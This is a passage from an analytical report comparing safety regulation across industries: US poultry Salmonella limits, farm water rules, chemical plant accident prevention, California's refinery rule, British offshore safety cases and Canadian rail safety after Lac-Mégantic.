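Meanwhile, the poultry limits did fall. By 2020, a plant could have Salmonella on at most 9.8% of its broiler carcasses, down from 20% in 1996, and FSIS had added a limit of 15.4% for chicken parts, according to *USDA's Salmonella standards for raw ground beef may change in 2020* (Food Safety News, 2020). The comparison is imperfect because FSIS now used a moving 52-week window of results. Still, these revisions are the best evidence in this history that a regulator can tighten its requirements based on experience. The plans may have helped companies improve, but FSIS based the new limits on its own testing of meat, as it had promised in 1996.

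The first attempt to go further concerned raw chicken products that are breaded and stuffed, such as chicken cordon bleu. They look cooked, so people may only warm them, which weakens the argument that cooking will kill the Salmonella. In April 2024, FSIS decided to treat these products as adulterated if the chicken in them contained at least one colony-forming unit (a measure of live bacteria) of Salmonella per gram. It cited 14 outbreaks since 1998.

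FSIS was due to start testing in May 2025, but the government postponed it. Beach (2026), in *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing*, reported that the department had previously approved the testing methods but now considered them too inaccurate because of false positives. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, called the delay unfounded and asked for the evidence. A standard that rests on one test result needs a reliable test, so the department's objection is reasonable if the department can support it.

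The second attempt, in August 2024, was much larger. FSIS proposed to treat raw chicken and ground turkey as adulterated based on how much Salmonella they contained and which types. *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that the threshold was 10 colony-forming units per gram and that the proposal singled out the most virulent types. The proposal would also have required poultry slaughterhouses to write procedures for preventing contamination and to monitor bacteria along their production lines, according to Daily Intake's *USDA withdraws proposed regulation on Salmonella contaminated poultry* (2025).

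Food Safety Tech's *USDA FSIS Withdraws Proposed Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* reported that the proposal drew 7,089 comments, most of them from organised letter-writing campaigns. FSIS (2025) withdrew it on 25 April 2025, three months into the Trump administration. According to *FSIS withdraws proposed Salmonella Framework* (Super, 2025), a report for the chicken industry, FSIS's legal authority to set the standards was among the issues that attracted the most comments. The agency's power to limit Salmonella was therefore still in dispute a quarter of a century after Supreme Beef. The change of government may have mattered more than the comments, but the withdrawal notice does not show whether it did.

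In its *Special Alert* (2025), FSIS committed only to considering whether to update the existing poultry limits. Its next step, in June 2026, was a voluntary pilot. According to The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026), a plant can either measure Salmonella at several points along its line or add a tested control point for Salmonella to its HACCP plan. Participants may ask to do less routine carcass testing.

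People who hold the learning view could find some hope in the pilot, because measurements from inside many plants might show which controls work and what limit is achievable. But the plants that volunteer may well be the better ones, and the pilot does not oblige FSIS to turn the results into a standard.

### Farm water moves the other way

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates fruit and vegetables, replaced numeric limits with a duty to assess risk. Its 2015 produce safety rule limited ordinary E. coli in water that growers apply to crops before harvest. The geometric mean, an average that gives less weight to extreme readings, could not exceed 126 colony-forming units per 100 millilitres, and the estimated level below which 90% of samples would fall could not exceed 410. Farmers who used untreated river or canal water would have had to take at least 20 samples over two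 to four years to calculate these figures.

The numbers came from federal guidelines for swimming water. Farmers complained that the tests were complicated and expensive, and it was unclear how well the results would predict whether lettuce was safe to eat. The FDA postponed the requirements before most farms had to meet them.

In the spring of 2018, romaine lettuce contaminated with E. coli O157:H7 made 210 people ill and killed five. Investigators found the outbreak strain in an irrigation canal near a large cattle feedlot in the Yuma growing region of Arizona. An average of water samples taken over several years could easily miss a brief burst of contamination from such a source, but a farmer who looked at the surrounding land would at least notice the feedlot.

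In May 2024, the FDA dropped these limits for most crops. Farms must now assess their water in writing each year, considering the source, nearby land, the weather and the crop. If they find a hazard linked to animals or human waste on neighbouring land, they must act on it promptly, within the same growing season. Testing can form part of the assessment but is usually optional.

In this case, an outbreak helped to replace a numeric standard with a duty to plan, although the 2015 limits had already caused problems because of their cost and complexity. Farm plans could not have supplied the evidence for the change, because the assessments did not yet exist. The FDA kept one numeric limit, which requires that water used during or after harvest, for example to wash produce, contain no detectable ordinary E. coli in 100 millilitres.

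## Accident prevention plans at chemical plants

Two federal rules require American chemical plants and oil refineries to plan against explosions and toxic leaks, but largely leave the choice of safeguards to the companies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added requirements for safer technology in 2017 and 2024. It repealed the first set before plants had to comply, and has proposed dropping most of the second. California, by contrast, ordered its refineries in 2017 to adopt safer designs wherever feasible.

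### What the two rules require

Congress called for both rules in 1990, six years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its process safety management rule in 1992 to protect workers. EPA followed in 1996 with a risk management rule to protect people nearby. The EPA rule has three tiers, and the prevention duties in the strictest are "fundamentally identical" to OSHA's, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to amend the rule. The lightest tier is for processes that have had no accident with off-site effects in five years and whose worst possible accident would not reach places such as schools or hospitals.

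Some refineries use hydrofluoric acid to make a high-octane ingredient of gasoline. If the acid leaks, it can form a toxic cloud that drifts along the ground. Under the OSHA rule, a refinery that uses the acid must first do a hazard analysis. A team that includes at least one employee with experience of the unit identifies what could fail, such as a pump seal. The team records the likely consequences and the existing safeguards, such as gas detectors and water sprays. The refinery must update the analysis at least every five years.

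The refinery must also write operating procedures for starting the unit, running it and shutting it down in an emergency, and it must certify every year that they are current. It also needs a procedure for making changes. Before managers fit a pipe made of a different alloy or raise the operating temperature, for example, they must assess in writing how the change would affect safety. The refinery must audit its compliance every three years, and its own staff may do the audit.

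EPA's rule adds duties that concern the surrounding area. The refinery must estimate how far a dangerous cloud would travel if its largest acid vessel released all its contents. It must also list its recent accidents, coordinate with the local emergency services and send EPA a summary called a risk management plan. It does not need EPA to approve the plan before it operates.

The rules require planning, but they also require equipment to comply with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", which mostly means codes written by engineering societies and trade associations. These codes may specify how thick a pipe wall has to be, but they don't usually cover whether a refinery should use hydrofluoric acid at all.

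### How a refinery can decline a safer design

Suppose an engineer on the team proposes converting the unit to sulphuric acid, which is dangerous to touch but does not form the same kind of cloud. Managers find that the conversion would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The OSHA rule requires them to resolve the team's recommendations and document their decisions. Under OSHA's enforcement guidance, they may decline a recommendation if it is infeasible or if another measure would protect workers well enough. The managers write that the water sprays are adequate and close the item. If the evidence for the sprays is sound, the refinery has complied with the law, and an auditor will find the file complete.

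The team did not have to consider sulphuric acid. In 1996, some commenters asked EPA to make plants study safer technologies. EPA refused because it believed hazard analysis teams already suggested such alternatives when they were worthwhile.

The Clean Air Act separately imposes a general duty on operators to design and maintain a safe facility. In theory, EPA could use this duty against a refinery that rejected an obviously better design, but a duty this general is hard to enforce before an accident. National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review* (2026) reports that EPA published a rule in September 2026 excluding the duty from the requirements that a plant's main air permit must include. Members of the public can petition EPA to object to such a permit, so the rule removes one way for them to challenge a plant over the duty.

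### The rules of 2017 and 2024

In April 2013, a fertiliser warehouse in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety that August, which led to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017). The rule required some plants to analyse safer technologies and alternatives as part of their hazard analysis. According to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026), this requirement applied to chemical manufacturers, paper manufacturers and makers of petroleum and coal products.

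Such an analysis ranks safety measures by how much they depend on equipment and people working as intended. The best option is an inherently safer design, which removes or reduces the hazard, for example by replacing hydrofluoric acid or storing less of it. Passive safeguards, such as a containment wall, come second because they work without anyone or anything activating them. Active safeguards, such as alarms and automatic valves, come third because they can fail to operate. Procedures come last because they depend on people following them.

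Under the 2017 rule, the refinery in the example would have had to consider sulphuric acid and judge whether converting to it was practicable. The refinery could still have declined to convert even if it found that doing so was practicable. The rule therefore improved the planning duty without adding a substantive standard.

EPA published the rule a week before Donald Trump first took office. The new administration delayed it and then repealed most of it in December 2019, before the main duties applied. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019) justified the repeal on the grounds that improving compliance at a subset of plants would be better than imposing new requirements on many more.

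In 2024, the Biden administration brought the analysis back for refineries and chemical manufacturers. Some also had to act on it, namely plants close to another such plant, plants that had recently had an accident, and refineries using hydrofluoric acid. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) explains that these plants had to put in place at least one practicable passive measure, or a combination of active or procedural measures that protected people about as well.

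For the first time, the federal programme required refineries to act if their analysis of options found a practicable safeguard. The requirement was modest, because a refinery could keep its hydrofluoric acid if it built a suitable barrier, and EPA did not specify how much risk the barrier had to remove.

Plants have until 10 May 2027 to comply. In March 2025, EPA announced that it was reconsidering the rule, and on 24 February 2026 it proposed to remove the duties to analyse and install safer technology at existing plants. Companies would need to do only an initial analysis, and only for new processes, but this requirement would cover every industry in the strictest tier. EPA argues that such studies are most useful while a process is still being designed. That is plausible, since a design is cheaper to change than a built plant, but the proposal leaves out existing units that may run for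 decades more.

EPA had not finalized the proposal when Earthjustice published *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* on 24 September 2026. The agency had expected to finish in late 2026, according to an earlier Mondaq alert, also called *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026). Unless EPA finalizes the proposal before May, the 2024 duties will apply.

### Cost and competence

Industry has objected to these duties from the start. Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA final rule amends chemical plant risk management requirements* reported that the head of the refiners' trade association criticised the 2017 rule immediately. Refiners and chemical companies have long argued that the engineers who run a process know much better than EPA which design suits it. They also argue that a supposedly safer design may only move the risk. For example, a plant that stores less chlorine needs more deliveries,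 and a refinery that switches to sulphuric acid uses far more acid, which it must truck in or regenerate on site.

Coglianese and Lazer's analysis supports this objection when it is applied to a federal list of approved designs. The objection is weaker when applied to the 2024 rule, which still let the company choose the safeguard.

The objection on cost is harder to dismiss. EPA's 2026 proposal estimates what companies would save each year if it dropped or cut back the 2024 duties:

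| Duty | Estimated saving per year |
|---|---|
| Installing safeguards | $168.7 million |
| Judging whether safer designs are practicable | $27.0 million |
| Initial analysis of safer technologies | $18.5 million |
| Giving hazard information to the public | $12.7 million |
| Employee participation plans | $11.0 million |
| Outside audits | $1.9–7.5 million |
| Explaining in the plan why the plant declined certain recommendations | $0.13 million |

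Installing safeguards accounts for about two-thirds of companies' total spending and costs nearly four times as much as all the preceding analysis. Companies therefore have a much stronger reason to fight a duty to install safeguards than a duty to analyse, which may be why planning duties so often pass without a duty to install. These figures count only what companies spend and leave out the accidents that the safeguards might prevent.

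EPA justifies the proposal partly on the grounds that accidents were already falling before the 2024 rule. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements As Key* (2026) reports that plants had 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023, a drop of 45%. The Environmental Protection Network replied in *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that the decline does not prove the older programme was sufficient, and counted 335 accidents with effects beyond the plant over the same period. The decline shows that accidents can fall without a duty to install safer technology, but not how far they would have fallen with one.

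EPA also wants to remove duties where no specific data show that they have reduced or would reduce accidents. Such federal data could hardly exist for the safer-technology duties, because plants have not yet had to comply with either version. The best available substitute is data from New Jersey, which has required many plants to review inherently safer technology since 2008. EPA looked at accidents there for its 2019 rule and saw no clear effect. But serious accidents are rare in any single state, so an improvement would be easy to miss. New Jersey also required companies only to study safer technology, not to adopt it.

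### What EPA learned from the plans

By 2017, EPA had been collecting risk management plans for almost two decades. Each plan lists the plant's recent accidents in a common format, so EPA could see which kinds of plants had the most accidents. In 2024 it used this information to focus the new duties on refineries and chemical manufacturers. This supports the learning view, since companies' plans helped officials decide where to set a binding requirement.

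However, EPA had used the same accident reports in 2019 to argue that a small group of plants caused much of the problem and that better enforcement would deal with them. The reports showed where accidents happened but not whether a new duty was worth its cost, and each administration answered that question differently.

The plans also lacked the information EPA most needed to write a design standard. A company sends EPA a summary and keeps the full hazard analysis at the plant. EPA could learn from the summary how far a cloud of acid might drift, but not that an engineer had proposed eliminating the acid and managers had refused. The 2024 rule would have filled part of this gap by requiring plants to explain in their plans why they had declined certain recommendations, such as those on natural hazards, backup power and the siting of buildings. EPA proposes to drop this requirement, the last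 item in the table, which would save only about $130,000 a year nationwide.

In 1999, Congress restricted public access to the parts of the plans that describe the effects of a release beyond the site, because of security concerns. As a result, residents who might have pressed a plant to change its design could not look up its worst-case scenario online.

The Chemical Safety Board is a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot issue rules. In 2002 it reviewed 167 serious accidents caused by chemical reactions and reported that more than half involved chemicals that neither OSHA's nor EPA's rule covered. It recommended that both agencies extend their rules to reactive hazards. Both had the power to do so but neither did, so the board's findings did not lead to a standard.

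The Clean Air Act gives EPA especially clear power to set standards because it explicitly allows rules about design and equipment. By contrast, FSIS lost in court over Salmonella partly because its statute did not let it limit contamination that arrived with the meat. But EPA can also remove standards without new legislation, since a federal appeals court confirmed in 2018 that it may use the same authority to amend its accident rules. EPA has repeatedly changed direction when a new president took office.

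### Contra Costa County and California's refineries

Contra Costa County, across the bay from San Francisco, has several refineries close to people's homes. In 1993, a plant in Richmond leaked concentrated sulphuric acid, and more than 20,000 people sought medical care. An explosion at a refinery elsewhere in the county killed a worker in 1997. The next year, the county adopted an Industrial Safety Ordinance that required refineries and large chemical plants to use inherently safer systems "to the greatest extent feasible". A company that considered such a system infeasible had to document why in detail. Richmond adopted a similar ordinance for its own plants in 2002.

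An ordinance required Chevron to adopt safer designs where feasible, but the company knew of a safer design for piping at its Richmond refinery and did not adopt it. On 6 August 2012, a corroded pipe there burst. The vapour caught fire, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment. The Chemical Safety Board found that over the previous ten years, Chevron employees had recommended at least six times that the company inspect such piping more thoroughly or replace it with a more resistant steel. Managers had not effectively acted on this advice. The refinery's most recent hazard analysis of the unit had mentioned corrosion only in general terms.

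One reason may be that nobody outside Chevron had looked closely enough. The board reported that California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, had spent only about 150 inspector hours on planned inspections of the refinery in the six years before the fire. It recommended a stronger requirement to use safer designs, reviews of how equipment deteriorates, and more regulators with technical training. It also urged California to require refineries to submit safety cases, but the state did not adopt that requirement.

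California's refinery rule took effect in October 2017. When a hazard analysis finds that a major accident is possible, a team must look for ways to remove or reduce the hazard, starting with inherently safer designs. As adopted, the rule allowed a company to reject the team's recommendation only if the recommendation was based on a factual error, was irrelevant to process safety or was infeasible, and cost alone could not make it infeasible. The company could also substitute a measure at least as effective.

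In Richmond, Chevron would have had to put the proposal to replace the pipe through this process and could not have let it lapse. An inspector could have asked for the written reasons and disputed them. Chevron would still have judged feasibility first, but its judgment would not have been final.

### Why the duty hardened in California

California had several advantages over EPA. The county charged plants fees to pay for engineers who audited each plant regularly. After the fire, the state used a fee on refineries to enlarge its own inspection team. Inspectors who return to the same few refineries can learn enough to challenge a claim that a design is infeasible. EPA's programme covers roughly 12,000 facilities, including water treatment works and cold stores, and most of them will rarely see a federal inspector.

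The small number of refineries also made the rule easier to write. Coglianese and Lazer argue that regulators can prescribe more when firms are alike. California's refineries resemble one another far more than the facilities EPA regulates do.

Accidents kept local people concerned about plant safety, and the United Steelworkers, a union that represents many refinery workers, continued to work on the issue after news coverage faded. The union had members who understood the equipment and would be the first hurt if it failed. It campaigned for the state rule, which gave workers' representatives a place on the teams that analyse hazards.

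California also had the legal power to act. The Clean Air Act lets states and local governments set stricter accident rules than EPA's, and federal law lets states run their own workplace safety programmes if they are at least as effective as OSHA's. California had more political continuity than Washington, since the same party held the governorship from the year before the fire until after the rule took effect. Because all these conditions were present together, the case cannot show which of them was essential.

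The rule's history gives the learning view moderate support. The idea of requiring the safest feasible design had been in the county's ordinance for 19 years before the state adopted it, and local inspectors had experience applying it. The rule's reviews of deteriorating equipment came from the investigation of the fire. Much less of the rule's content seems to have come from companies' plans, since Chevron's hazard analysis had failed to describe the danger properly. Officials learned mostly by auditing plants and investigating an accident.

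Even the California rule left many decisions to the companies. When it took effect, two refineries near Los Angeles were using a modified form of hydrofluoric acid, although other refineries had long used sulphuric acid for the same job. The regional air quality agency considered a rule to phase out the hydrofluoric acid, but in 2019 it accepted the refineries' promises of additional safeguards instead.

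## Safety cases for North Sea oil platforms and safety management on Canadian railways

Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, while California declined to require them from its refineries. An operator may not run a British platform until a government agency accepts its case that the risk of a major accident is as low as is reasonably practicable. Canadian railways have had to write their own safety management systems since 2001, but no official had to accept a railway's system before its trains ran, and the law set no level of risk that a system had to achieve. In 2013, a runaway train from a railway with no working safety management system killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec.

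### Piper Alpha

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the British part of the North Sea and killed 167 people. Inspectors from the Department of Energy had visited the platform weeks earlier. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that their inspections had missed obvious faults and were "superficial to the point of being of little use" for judging whether the platform was safe (quoted in Steinzor 2011, *Lessons from the North Sea*).

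Cullen blamed this partly on a shortage of inspectors and poor guidance, but he also doubted that such inspections could ever show how well an operator managed safety. An inspector can find a corroded valve but is unlikely to be on board when one shift forgets to tell the next that a pump is out of service.

The Department of Energy was also responsible for promoting oil production, so Cullen recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, take over offshore safety. He wanted broad goals to replace many of the detailed rules. Norway had already made this change after the Alexander L. Kielland rig capsized in 1980, killing 123 people. According to *Deepwater aftermath*, by the consultancy Risktec, the industry accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. The 1992 safety case regulations came into force in 1993, and by November 1995 HSE had accepted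 a safety case for every installation.

Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* explains that operators did not have time to make every necessary improvement before the deadline. HSE therefore accepted many early safety cases on the promise that operators would improve the analysis, the equipment or both.

### What HSE accepts

A safety case describes the platform, identifies the hazards that could cause a major accident, and argues with evidence that the operator has controlled each one. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) reports that most cases are several hundred pages long. The operator must consult workers' safety representatives when preparing the case but may reject their proposals.

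HSE officials seldom reject a case outright. They usually ask for more detail or a better justification, and the operator revises the case until the officials are satisfied. An operator that then fails to do what it committed to in the case breaches the regulations. The operator must also review the case at least every five years and submit proposed changes to HSE.

Reviewing safety cases and inspecting installations takes a lot of skilled labour. According to the Transportation Research Board, HSE's offshore division had about 125 employees for roughly 320 installations and reviewed about 100 safety cases a year. It billed operators for the hours it spent on these reviews. Teams of specialists carried out its inspections, which lasted two or three days. In 2015, HSE found more than 750 instances of non-compliance through inspections and investigations but issued only 35 enforcement notices,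 because officials usually worked with the operator to fix the problem. That ratio could mean either that cooperation works or that HSE is lenient.

Britain also kept some specific rules. For example, under HSE's code of practice, a platform should normally have enough enclosed lifeboat places for 150% of the people on board. Operators can use another standard if they can justify it.

### The "reasonably practicable" test

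The requirement that gives safety cases their force predates them. In 1949, the Court of Appeal heard a claim by the widow of a coal miner killed when the side of a roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith said the mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a precaution only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Parliament put the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" into the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which covers employers generally.

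According to Steinzor, HSE's offshore guidance valued a life at £1 million and generally multiplied this by six to decide whether a safety measure's cost was out of proportion to its benefit. The industry also typically treated a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as the highest risk any worker should face.

Suppose a platform has 100 people on board and 20 years left to run. Its engineers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 of them. A blast wall would halve that chance. The number of deaths the wall can be expected to prevent is

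20 deaths × 20 years × 0.0005 = 0.2

At £1 million per life, the wall is worth £200,000. Multiplying by six gives a limit of £1.2 million.

| Cost of the wall | Cost divided by benefit | Must the operator build it? |
|---|---|---|
| £150,000 | 0.75 | Yes, because it is worth more than it costs |
| £800,000 | 4 | Yes, because the cost is not grossly disproportionate |
| £2 million | 10 | No |

In the middle row, the operator could refuse under ordinary cost-benefit analysis but not under this test. The test also differs from California's 2017 refinery rule, under which cost alone could never excuse a company.

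The answer depends heavily on the engineers' first estimate of the chance of an explosion. If that chance is really 1 in 250, the wall prevents 0.8 deaths, the limit rises to £4.8 million, and the operator must build even the £2 million wall. No platform has run long enough to show which estimate is right. An operator that wants to save money therefore has a reason to prefer the lower one, and the strictness of the test depends on how hard the official questions that estimate.

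HSE avoids some of this difficulty by comparing the operator's safeguards with good practice in the industry, which it determines through discussions with employers, trade associations, unions and others. The comparison lets the standard rise without new legislation, because an operator would struggle to argue that a blast wall is impracticable once most similar platforms have one. But it is a weak test if the whole industry neglects the same hazard.

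The Transportation Research Board classes safety cases as management-based regulation, which accurately describes the document itself. But an official who can refuse a safety case because it leaves out a practicable safeguard is applying a substantive standard, even if that standard isn't numerical.

The British experience is therefore limited evidence for the learning view. Parliament enacted the standard 18 years before the safety case regulations, so the standard did not come from the plans. The regulations added a way to apply a general duty to each platform before an accident instead of mostly after one.

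### Steinzor's objections

In April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig lost control of an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died and about 5 million barrels of oil escaped. Many experts urged the United States to adopt safety cases, but Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, thought this would be a mistake.

One of her main objections is that only the company, its consultants, officials and sometimes a worker representative may see a full safety case, whereas American air and water pollution permits are public. This objection is strong. The Transportation Research Board's committee could not review a case that HSE had approved, so outsiders have little way of knowing how strictly HSE applies the test.

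Steinzor's objection to Britain's spending limit is weaker. She argues that Britain expects companies to spend no more than £1 million (then about $1.58 million) to save a life, when EPA was using $8.8 million. But she also reports the multiplier of six, which raises the British limit to about $9.5 million. The higher figure fits the law better, because a limit of £1 million would not allow for "gross disproportion".

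Her point about the 1 in 1,000 limit is better supported. Operators must keep the risk below that limit where they reasonably can, but the limit is high. A worker who faced that risk every year for 30 years would have about a 3% chance of being killed. The US Supreme Court suggested in 1980 that a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 risk of death from breathing petrol vapour to be significant.

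Steinzor also doubts that safety cases change what happens on a platform. Consultants write many of them using quantitative models that few workers can follow. HSE inspected 100 installations for a review published in 2007 and rated the physical condition of more than half as "poor". Inspectors also tested the ventilation systems that are supposed to keep smoke and gas out of the crew's refuge, and found some degree of failure in 64% of the tests. Managers often relied on written risk assessments to justify running with worn equipment. The accepted safety cases had clearly not kept these platforms in good repair, but the regulator itself looked for the problem and published what it found.

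BP had long operated under the North Sea system, and Steinzor asks why it had not followed better safety practices in the Gulf. Supporters of safety cases could reply that a company may well behave differently where the law requires less.

The safety record does not settle the argument. When Steinzor wrote, British waters had gone 22 years without another disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. But the previous disaster she names, the collapse of the Sea Gem rig, happened 23 years before Piper Alpha. If such disasters occur at random about once every 23 years, there is a 38% chance of going 22 years without one even if safety has not improved.

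Injury figures are more plentiful, but injuries such as slips on deck provide little evidence about the risk of an explosion. European waters had more frequent lost-time injuries than American waters but fewer recorded injuries in total, according to data that drilling contractors volunteered for 2009. Norway's regulator tracks warning signs such as gas leaks and loss of well control, and combines them into an index. The regulator estimated that the risk of a major accident had fallen by about half in a decade, according to the Transportation Research Board. This estimate is better evidence than injury counts, but the regulator was assessing its own work, and Norway has no comparison group.

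### What the United States did instead

The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill sided with the supporters of safety cases. The sociologist Hopkins, in *Explaining “Safety Case”*, quotes the commission's call for a "risk-based performance approach specific to individual facilities", similar to the North Sea's. The Center for Progressive Reform, whose president at the time was Steinzor, criticised the commission for this in *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation*.

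Six months after the explosion, the government required offshore operators to have a safety and environmental management system rather than a safety case. The system includes a hazard analysis, written operating procedures, training and a process for managing changes. Officials had proposed this kind of requirement in 2006, after accident investigations showed that their many technical rules did little to improve communication between operators and contractors or the analysis of hazardous jobs. The idea therefore came from experience with specific rules, and the disaster led the government to adopt it.

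The new duty resembled the management part of a safety case, but no official had to accept an operator's system, and at first operators audited themselves. Officials told the Transportation Research Board that operators seemed more interested in documenting their systems than in applying them, and that many used standard templates that did not fit their operations. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which took over offshore safety in 2011, replaced self-audits with outside audits. It could not accredit the auditors itself, so it gave that job to a centre run by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association.

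Meanwhile, the specific rules became stricter. A driller lines a well with steel pipe, called casing, and pumps cement into the gap between the pipe and the rock. If the pipe lies against one side of the hole, the cement may leave a channel through which gas can rise. A 2016 well-control rule therefore required "adequate centralization" of the pipe but let operators choose how to achieve it. Other rules are more prescriptive, such as those that set out how to cement each type of casing and those that make operators follow an industry standard for blowout preventers, the large valves meant to seal a well in an emergency.

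These changes are weak evidence for the learning view, because the well-control rule dealt with the kind of failure that destroyed the Deepwater Horizon and owed little to what officials read in companies' management systems. They count against a strong form of the substitution view, since the planning duty did not stop the government from adding specific rules six years later. But the agency already had the legal power to write such rules and had hundreds in force. Those rules have also proved easier to change than Britain's general duty. The Trump administration loosened parts of the 2016 rule in 2019, and the Biden administration reversed some of those changes in 2023.

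American enforcement also remained very different from Britain's. In 2016, about 120 inspectors carried out more than 20,000 inspections and issued nearly 2,400 notices of non-compliance. Most visits lasted a few hours and followed a checklist. The Transportation Research Board notes that inspectors need a much deeper understanding of offshore work to check a management system than the agency had previously needed from many of them.

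### Canada's railways before the accident

Canada's 2001 regulations required each federal railway to have a safety management system. The system had to contain safety goals, risk assessments, clear responsibilities, procedures for following the rules, and a way to monitor results. Transport Canada, the federal transport department, would audit the systems. Railways still had to follow operating rules and undergo inspections of their track and equipment.

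In November 2013, Auditor General Michael Ferguson reported that Transport Canada had completed only 26% of its planned railway safety audits over three years. The Tyee's *Transport Canada completes 26 per cent of required safety audits* (2013) quotes him as saying that most of the completed audits were narrow and gave assurance on "only a few aspects" of the railways' systems.

Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that his staff had not examined the railways' own practices and could not comment on how well their systems worked, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He found that Transport Canada did not know how well those systems worked either.

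### The Lac-Mégantic derailment

On the evening of 5 July 2013, a Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway train stopped for the night on a slope at Nantes, about seven miles from Lac-Mégantic. It had one engineer and was hauling 7.7 million litres of crude oil in 72 tank cars. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* describes what followed.

The engineer set hand brakes on seven vehicles at the front, the locomotives and two others, but on none of the tank cars. He left the locomotives' air brakes on while testing the hand brakes, so the test could not show whether the hand brakes would hold by themselves. The lead locomotive had been running badly and was giving off thick smoke. He reported this, agreed with a controller to leave the problem until morning, and took a taxi to his hotel.

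The locomotive caught fire about an hour after the train had stopped. Firefighters shut down the engine to put the fire out, in keeping with railway instructions. But with no engine running, the air brakes slowly lost pressure. At about 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour and derailed in the centre of town, where the oil exploded and burned, killing 47 people.

The railway's management system should have dealt with several of these hazards in advance, such as leaving oil trains on a slope overnight and relying on a single engineer to secure them. According to The Canadian Press' *Lax safety, infrequent audits among 18 factors that led to Lac-Megantic disaster*, the board found that the railway had a weak safety culture and no functioning system for managing risk. The board also found that Transport Canada had not audited the railway often or thoroughly enough.

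Elizabeth May, a member of parliament, summarizes more of the board's findings in *Transport Canada's final report on Lac-Megantic*. The department knew that the railway had made significant changes to its operations but did not make sure that the railway dealt with the risks. When the department's Quebec office found problems, it did not check whether the railway had carried out its plans to correct them, and unsafe practices continued. Transport Canada thus had some of the information that regulators would gain according to the learning view, but did not act on it.

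### The rules that followed

Less than three weeks after the derailment, Transport Canada issued an emergency order that required at least two crew members on trains carrying dangerous goods in tank cars and banned railways from leaving such trains unattended on a main track. Later rules set a minimum number of hand brakes based on the train's weight and the slope. In 2015, the government adopted a new tank car standard requiring thicker steel and fire protection, and phased out the older type of car for crude oil.

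The Transportation Safety Board also wanted physical safeguards for parked trains carrying dangerous goods. Its final report recommended chocks, advanced brakes or derails, according to Thomas in *TSB cites lax Transport Canada oversight in Lac-Mégantic disaster*. A derail tips a runaway car off the rails before it can pick up speed. Nantes had one that night, but it protected the main track from cars on the siding, and the oil train was on the main track.

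The new requirements for crews, brakes and tank cars are substantive standards, mostly prescriptive rules. Their content came from the accident and the investigation, and there is little sign that it came from the railways' 12 years of safety plans. The speed of the emergency order also shows that Transport Canada already had the legal power to require two-person crews. Until then, it had lacked a reason that seemed pressing enough to use that power.

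### Whether the plans displaced inspection

Critics argue that safety management systems replaced government oversight. The Tyee describes a shift from overseeing railways directly to checking the systems the railways had designed for themselves. Transport Canada has replied that the systems were meant to add to its rules and inspections.

The government's account of its intention is plausible, because the rules remained in force and inspectors kept working. Federal inspectors examined the oil train's cars on the morning of its last trip, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada. They found minor defects on two cars, which the railway fixed. As with Piper Alpha, a recent equipment inspection did not reveal how dangerously people were working. More inspections of this kind might not have prevented either disaster.

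Transport Canada mostly did not audit the railways' systems, although audits were supposed to cover the risks that equipment inspections miss. The 26% figure shows that the government relied on the plans without finding out whether they worked, which is a slightly different failing from the one the critics describe. It does not show that inspections fell after 2001.

The department did improve after 2013. It hired more inspectors, rewrote the safety management regulations in 2015 to specify in more detail what a system must contain, and audited all the railways against them. In 2021, however, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Follow-up Audit on Rail Safety* found that the department still had not measured whether the systems were effective, although reports had been recommending this for 14 years, and had not used the results of its audits to decide what to inspect. In response,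 Transport Canada's *Minister Alghabra receives the Office of the Auditor General's 2021 report* (2021) said the department had acted on all the 2013 recommendations, but the auditors had judged its progress unsatisfactory in two of the six areas they examined.

A witness for the department told a parliamentary committee that linking particular parts of a safety system to better results was a "very difficult" next step, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. This is a fair defence, since serious accidents are rare and many things affect them. But it also means that after two decades of planning duties, officials could tell whether a railway's system complied with the regulations but not yet whether it made trains safer.

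### Why the two countries' results differed

The legal differences could explain a good deal. Under Britain's approach, the railway would have needed official acceptance before letting one person run an oil train. An official could have asked how that person would secure 10,000 tons on a slope, and what would happen if the locomotive shut down. The railway would also have had to show that adding a second crew member, or parking somewhere flatter, would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk was worth. Under Canada's 2001 regulations, it could make the change without showing this.

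The American offshore experience supports the same conclusion. Oil companies there had to write management systems that no official accepted, and many produced generic paperwork. Some of the same companies work in the North Sea, so the type of industry cannot be the whole explanation.

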